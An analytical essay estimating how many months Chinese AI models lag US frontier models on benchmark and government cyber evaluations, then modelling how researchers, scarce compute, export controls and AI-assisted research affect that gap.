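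*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), calculates K3's lag as 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second range uses an early estimate of K3's score, 155.5, which falls between the scores of GPT-5.3 Codex, released in February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March. The estimate's 90% confidence interval of 153.9 to 158.2 corresponds to a lag of about three to seven months, based on Epoch AI's scores for American models.

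scaling01 preferred the second index because agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the first. These skills are useful, but they are also the ones developers train for hardest. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, reached a similar judgement less formally: at least four months behind overall, and probably six.

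K3 did worst at hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested it together in July and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code into a working attack. The other, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step break-in to a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The exact ExploitBench percentages below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

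| | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

K3 completed the whole break-in once in ten attempts, while the most reliable American models completed it six or seven times. The institutes called their results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run. They had also switched off some safeguards on the American models, so ordinary customers could not get the same results from those models.

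None of this contradicts K3's strong rankings. Moonshot published 35 benchmark results at launch, and scaling01 found no hacking tests among them. The company may have put little effort into a skill that most of its customers don't need. A lag in hacking is therefore weaker evidence of China's general research ability than a lag across many fields would be, but it matters a great deal to governments worried about attacks.

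### How far to trust the evaluators

CAISI has an interest in finding that America leads, because it belongs to a department that wants this to be true. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, publicly presented the K3 results as evidence of an American lead. But CAISI chose its tests for V4 Pro before seeing the results, and it has since published findings that suit its department less well. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, a lag of only four months.

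The British results agree fairly well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 four months behind on 70 short hacking tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated networks. AISI works closely with CAISI, so this is not a fully independent check. AISI also acknowledged that it had made no special effort to get the best out of open models and had therefore probably underestimated them slightly. For example, GLM-5.2's maths scores were 5% to 10% lower when CAISI left out a form of prompt that Z.ai recommends.

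Developers have a stronger interest than government testers in making their models look good, and they choose which results to publish. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about two months behind US models on the tests in the company's report, but eight months behind on tests by CAISI, a US government body. The choice of tests therefore accounts for a difference of about six months in the estimated gap.

Tuning to public tests may be part of the explanation. Developers can study a public benchmark and train for that kind of problem, and its questions can leak into the training data. PortBench avoids this because CAISI keeps the tasks private. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at programming, but on PortBench GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. American companies also tune their models, but Epoch AI noted that open models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, which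 suggests that developers of open models do more tuning. Epoch AI's own index relies on public benchmarks, so it probably understates the lags somewhat.

American companies also keep some strong models to themselves for a while. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, who estimated its level at about 161 points, one more than Fable 5. Because Fable 5 came out in June, a lag counted from its release leaves out about three and a half months in which Anthropic already had a model that good. Chinese laboratories also have unreleased models, so the true correction is smaller, but it probably still lengthens the lag.

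### What the gap looks like at equal cost

All these lags measure the gap between models at their best, regardless of price. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. A company with a fixed budget may therefore get more work out of the weaker model.

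The saving is much smaller when the alternative is a cheap American model. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, which had similar ability, on seven benchmarks. V4 Pro was cheaper on five, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. A low price per token also doesn't always mean a low total cost, because some models write far more before they answer. Mowshowitz noted that K3's published results all used its maximum effort, which typically takes many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol used in similar tests.

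The LessWrong post *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article* argued that buyers can close the gap by running a cheap model twice. If a model succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For most of the model pairs in the post, two attempts with a Chinese model were enough to match the leading American model at the time.

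But repeated attempts at a task are not independent. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work on their own, found that GPT-5 always succeeded at a third of tasks of about two hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on that last third, its overall success rate is 50%, and the formula gives 75% for two attempts. The true figure would be 58%, because a second attempt doesn't help with tasks the model always fails. The user also needs some way to tell which attempt worked.

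### Is China catching up?

The table lists each estimate by the release of the Chinese or open model it concerns, with the most recent first.

| Model | Evaluator | Tests | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4–5.3 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | Several fields | 6 |
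| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | Five fields | 8 |
| Open models, January to September 2025 | AISI | Hacking | 6–10 |
| DeepSeek models, mid-2025 | METR | Software tasks | About 6 |
| First to pass GPT-4, May 2024 | Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 |

The lags seem to shrink, but most of the rows are not comparable. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six between April and June, for example, but CAISI also changed its tests and dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly. GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro on PortBench, which CAISI used both times.

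K3's lag of about five months isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's average of seven. K3's figure is for its release day, when a model's lag is shortest, while Epoch AI's average also includes the time between releases. A new Chinese leader appeared about every two months between April and October 2026, so the average lag was about a month longer than the lag on release day. With that month added, K3's lag suggests an average of about six months, only slightly below Epoch AI's seven.

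AISI's two estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking are the best evidence of catching up, because they come from one institute using broadly the same method. The midpoint of the estimated range fell from eight months to five and a half between two groups of models about a year apart. The open models therefore made about 14.5 months of the closed models' progress in 12 months, roughly 20% faster. If that continued, they would draw level in about two years. But the two ranges overlap, so the lag may hardly have changed, and the earlier group may have included American open models.

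AISI also warned that its result could not be used to predict how soon open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In July, K3 was far from matching it. A few months later, GLM-5.3 scored 4% against Mythos Preview's 6%, which suggests that open models matched part of the jump in under six months.

METR's measurements would be a useful check because they cover several years. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. It found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were level with the frontier of late 2024. But the last Chinese model that METR added to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* before its May 2026 update was Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. METR added at least eight American models in the following six months. It has limited staff, and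 to test open models it also has to find a hosting company that will run them reliably without keeping its private tasks.

Forecasts of whether Chinese models will overtake American ones depend almost entirely on the index used. On the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 projected that they would do so in late 2027. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the extended trend lines never cross. Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year on that index and Z.ai 16.2, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and 25 for Anthropic.

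scaling01 also estimated how long China would take to reach the best American model of the day, which is a different question from how far back its present level lies. On the trend for all Chinese models, they would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. The same trend lines put K3 only six months behind. The future wait is longer because Mythos Preview was well above the American trend, and if American progress keeps speeding up, lags that look only at the past will keep making China seem closer than it is.

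A steady lag in months means only that China is keeping pace, and the gap in ability can still widen if progress speeds up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the frontier had been rising almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. A seven-month lag is about eight points at today's rate of 14 points a year, compared with about four at the earlier rate. Mowshowitz made the same point about K3, writing that "the months are denser now" even though it was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models.

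China has clearly closed much of the 14-month gap of May 2024. Since then, the broad measures best fit a lag that has varied between about four and eight months and may be shrinking slowly. Only the Artificial Analysis index supports the view that China has almost caught up.

The lag estimates don't show what causes the lag either. The number of researchers in China has grown steadily for years, and its leading laboratories have published their methods throughout. Neither can easily explain why the estimated lag is eight months in one spring and five that summer. That change has more to do with release dates and the choice of tests. Separating talent and openness from other causes would require comparing laboratories that differ in staff, chips or access to American models, because a lag between two countries combines all of these in one number.

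## Estimating what extra researchers are worth when computing power is scarce

Economists often treat research as a production process in which people and equipment can partly replace each other. In AI, the two inputs are researchers and research compute, which is the computing power a laboratory uses for experiments and training rather than for serving users. China has more researchers than the United States but far less compute, so this model gives a way to estimate what the extra researchers are worth.

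### Researchers and compute as substitutes

The value of extra researchers when compute is scarce depends mostly on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily a laboratory can make up for less compute with more researchers, or the reverse. If researchers become 10% more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that wants to keep its costs down will use about 20% more compute per researcher when the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is 0.5, it will use only about 5% more, because the two inputs are poor substitutes.

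The usual formula is

research effort = [a × C^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − a) × R^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where C is compute, R is the number of researchers, a is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes C^a × R^(1 − a).

As an illustration, take a country with twice its rival's researchers and one fifth of its compute, give the two inputs equal weight, and set the rival's inputs and effort to 1. With an elasticity of 0.5, every exponent is −1:

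1 / (0.5/0.2 + 0.5/2) = 1 / 2.75 = 0.36

| Elasticity | Effort with as many researchers as the rival | Effort with twice as many | Researchers needed to match the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.36 | No number is enough |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 5 times as many |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 2.4 times as many |

At an elasticity of 0.5, doubling the workforce hardly helps, because most of the new researchers lack the computing power to test their ideas. Even with unlimited researchers, the country would stay below 0.40. At an elasticity of 2, the same doubling brings it most of the way to its rival's level.

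### What laboratories' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek. They collected data on wages, headcounts, chip prices and training compute from 2014 to 2024. The dataset has 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year. They looked at how compute per employee changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

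Two versions of the model give contradictory answers. The first uses raw compute as the input. The price of a calculation fell sharply while wages rose, and laboratories bought far more compute per employee. This suggests that compute substitutes easily for labor, and the estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58.

In the second version, the input is the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest model. Those models grew so fast that the cost of each experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation got cheaper. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their money on compute, so they probably couldn't replace it with people. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero means that every researcher needs a fixed number of experiments,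 so extra researchers add nothing without more experiments.

In the illustration above, the country's research effort would be 92% of its rival's if the elasticity were 2.58, and 20% if the elasticity were zero and both countries trained models of the same size.

The data don't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they admit it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first estimate also changes with the data and method used. It drops to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of compute, which would make researchers and compute slightly harder to swap than in the middle row of the table. The headcounts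 include sales and office staff, and the data cover DeepSeek, the only Chinese laboratory, for just two years.

The second version is probably closer to how laboratories work, since some problems, such as Muon's instability, appear only in large models. But it is more favorable to Chinese laboratories than it looks, because a laboratory that trains a model with a fifth of the compute can test ideas at that size with a fifth of the research compute. Its researchers wouldn't have to wait for compute, but they would be improving a smaller model.

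### Whether small experiments are enough

If methods that work on small models also work on large ones, a laboratory with many researchers and few chips can find useful methods using little computing power. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested how much the gains from better methods depend on scale.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Starting from that finding, Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most components saved less than half of the compute. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs (an older type of network) to transformers, made training only 7.9 times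 as efficient.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating this trend to the size of 2023 training runs gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. A better rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data contributes another factor of 3.7, and the remaining changes a factor of about 2.6, for a combined gain of roughly 3,360-fold. The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

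Gundlach and colleagues concluded that companies with the most compute have gained most from better algorithms. This matters less for China than it first appears, because every Chinese laboratory already uses transformers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took several hundred times as much compute as the 2023 runs in the study. By the study's own reasoning, measured progress depends on the baseline, so a bigger laboratory's larger gain over an LSTM gives it no extra advantage over a competitor that also trains transformers.

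The implication for discovering new methods is more worrying for China. A method that helps large models enormously may look mediocre in a small test, and a laboratory that has only enough computing power for small tests would drop it. Hiring more people to run small tests wouldn't fix this, though they could find smaller improvements that work at every model size. Many of the published Chinese techniques seem to be of this kind. They are useful, but they contributed little of the total gain in this study.

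The evidence for these scale effects is not strong. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the 352-fold figure comes from a very long extrapolation. Ho and colleagues had allowed for such effects in some versions of their own model and found the effects negligible. The study also stops in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

### Ideas get harder to find

Extra researchers also lose value as ideas get harder to find, even when computing power is plentiful. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the growth of various technologies with the number of people working on them. Chipmakers doubled the density of their chips about every two years for decades, but by the end of that period they needed more than 18 times as many researchers to do it as in the early 1970s. Across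 the American economy, research effort had to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

AI research has so far been more rewarding than that. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites estimates from three areas of AI in which each doubling of research effort produced between 1.2 and 1.9 doublings of algorithmic efficiency. New ideas are still getting harder to find, but only slowly.

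These returns help explain why a country with less research effort need not keep falling further behind: it has more of the easy ideas left to find. If its effort grows at the same rate as its rival's, its algorithms end up a fixed distance behind. In the middle row of the table, its effort is 0.63 of the rival's. Returns of 1.2 would leave its algorithms 0.63^1.2, or 58%, as efficient as the rival's, and returns of 1.9 would leave them 42% as efficient. At the field's long-run efficiency gain of about 2.8-fold a year, that is a lag of six to ten months.

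That is close to the measured lag between Chinese and American models, but the match is partly luck, because the inputs are illustrative and the calculation ignores what the two countries learn from each other. The calculation is more useful for showing that a country can shorten its lag only if its research effort grows faster than its rival's. The number of researchers in China has been growing faster than the number in the United States, but China's share of the world's compute has not been growing faster than the American share.

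### How much compute each country has

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to an October 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives a narrower count that leaves out smuggled chips. It found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the total at the end of 2025, and that their share had been falling.

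Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, though the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median implies that China had about two million H100-equivalents, shared among a dozen laboratories and every other Chinese user of AI chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put OpenAI alone at 1.74 million on the same date and five American laboratories together at 6.1 million.

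These figures understate the compute available to Chinese laboratories because they exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. They also include compute used for purposes other than research and training. OpenAI spent only about half of its 2025 compute on research and training, and nobody has a reliable split for China.

Applying the formula to the national figures gives a rough estimate of what more researchers would be worth to China today. The table uses 1.2 researchers in China for each one in the United States, as in the NeurIPS count, and 10/72 of the US compute, again with equal weights.

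| Elasticity | Chinese effort relative to American | Gain from 10% more researchers | Gain from 10% more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 | 0.41 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.54 | 7% | 2.5% |

China's lead in researchers doesn't make up for its shortage of compute in any row. Whether 10% more researchers would help China much is far less certain, because that depends on an elasticity nobody has measured well. The equal weights are also a guess, and the formula treats each country as a single laboratory.

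China can't quickly make up its shortage of computing power with its own chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. The main obstacle is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, which would give it about 99 times as much computing power overall. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7% of the capacity of the largest American data centre.

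Software is another handicap. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training for some years. Some developers are switching to domestic chips anyway. Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

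### Export controls in late 2026

Before American policy tightened again, President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a strong chip from its previous generation. The Council on Foreign Relations warned in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so a sale of that size would have more than doubled China's computing power, which was equivalent to two million H100s at the end of 2025.

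Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China by 18 November 2026 despite having US approval, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Jensen Huang had resigned as chief executive the week before. American officials were asking who at Nvidia had overseen compliance with the export rules, and the board had taken direct charge of compliance.

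The same week, the Commerce Department moved to restrict chip exports to data centres that supply "significant volumes" of computing to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy Nvidia's best processors had been able to rent time on them in another country, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole* explains. The rule took effect on 19 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reported.

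If officials enforce the rule well, Chinese laboratories will lose compute that never appeared in the national totals. The effect could take about a year to appear, because models already in training may be little affected. Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) quotes Chinese experts as saying that the pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips. The pressure gives Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, but it doesn't increase Huawei's supply of memory.

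### Does scarcity force laboratories to be efficient?

A chip shortage pushes laboratories to invent ways to need fewer chips, but a laboratory that puts its best people on saving memory has fewer left for other problems. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the economist John Hicks argued that when an input becomes expensive, companies look for inventions that save it. This lends some support to the common claim that the shortage helps China, but Hicks's argument explains the direction of invention, not how much of it there is.

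DeepSeek is the usual example. It put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour, and later put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000. These figures cover only the chip time for particular training runs. They leave out earlier research, salaries and data, and the R1 figure also leaves out the cost of V3. Many people nevertheless compared them with the billions that American companies spend each year.

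The experiments left out of V3's cost are a large expense. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments rather than final training runs, and it saw the same pattern at other laboratories. Some Chinese laboratories told visitors that they split compute three to two between research and training. At that ratio, V3's cost would be about $14 million in chip time, excluding salaries and data.

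A fairer comparison is with the cost of a single American model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. V3 was impressive engineering, but it was weaker than Sonnet and came out well after it. Because training costs for a given level of ability were falling about fourfold a year, Amodei considered V3's cost roughly what the trend predicted. He was defending export controls and his own company's record, but his reasoning holds up if the Sonnet figure is right.

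DeepSeek hasn't treated efficiency as a substitute for compute. By the usual rule of thumb, V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and V4-Pro's, sixteen months later, took three times as many. The heads of Chinese labs also keep asking for more chips, which they would be unlikely to do if the shortage were an advantage.

American companies also have strong reasons to save compute. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so a method that saved 10% would be worth about $5 billion a year to the company. Chinese laboratories have a different incentive, because they may be unable to buy more chips at any price. This has probably influenced which techniques Chinese researchers develop, but there is little sign that it has made them improve efficiency faster overall. Even Moonshot's efficiency gain between K2 and K3 was close to the field's usual yearly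 rate.

### When AI does part of the research

These estimates count only human researchers, but AI systems do a growing share of the work. The best evidence on how much AI speeds up a laboratory's research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, compute and staffing.

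METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

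METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On the central estimate, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI made it roughly 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But AI assistants also run on chips, so this doesn't mean compute is unimportant.

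Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis might have been the best available evidence on whether researchers can replace compute at a frontier laboratory.

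METR's result may mean that the number of human researchers will matter less and compute will matter more. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a laboratory's workforce is its human staff plus the number of AI researchers its chips can run. Suppose an American laboratory has 1,000 people and enough chips to run the equivalent of 10,000 more, while a Chinese one has 2,000 people and a fifth of the chips, enough to run 2,000 more. The American workforce is then 11,000 to the Chinese laboratory's 4,000, nearly three times as large despite having half as many people. Chips that are running AI researchers also can't run experiments, which hurts most where chips are scarce.

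Alternatively, Chinese laboratories may get the same help a little later. A strong open-weight model can assist every laboratory in the country, including those that could not have built it. If Chinese models are six months behind, their usefulness for research may be about six months behind too.

The two readings lead to different lags. Suppose China starts six months behind and the American pace doubles. If the Chinese pace doesn't change, then after a year the best Chinese model will match the best American model from nine months earlier. If the Chinese pace also doubles, but six months after the American pace does, the lag will still be six months at the end of the year, though the gap in ability will have doubled.

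Human researchers could also become more valuable for a while. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that if AI can do only some parts of research, the rest can become a bottleneck, and extra AI labour is then worth less without more people. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. While that remains true, a country with many skilled researchers has an advantage in the work that AI can't do, provided they have enough compute to test their ideas. In the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks as AI improves.

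Fully automating AI research would favour whoever has the most chips, though perhaps only up to a point. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* acknowledges that if experiments must get larger as frontier models do, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers would have to wait for compute. Chinese laboratories may also get comparable AI assistants later than public tests suggest, because American laboratories use their newest models internally before releasing them. And a Chinese laboratory that downloads an equally good assistant six months later, with a fifth of the chips, can run only a fifth as many copies.
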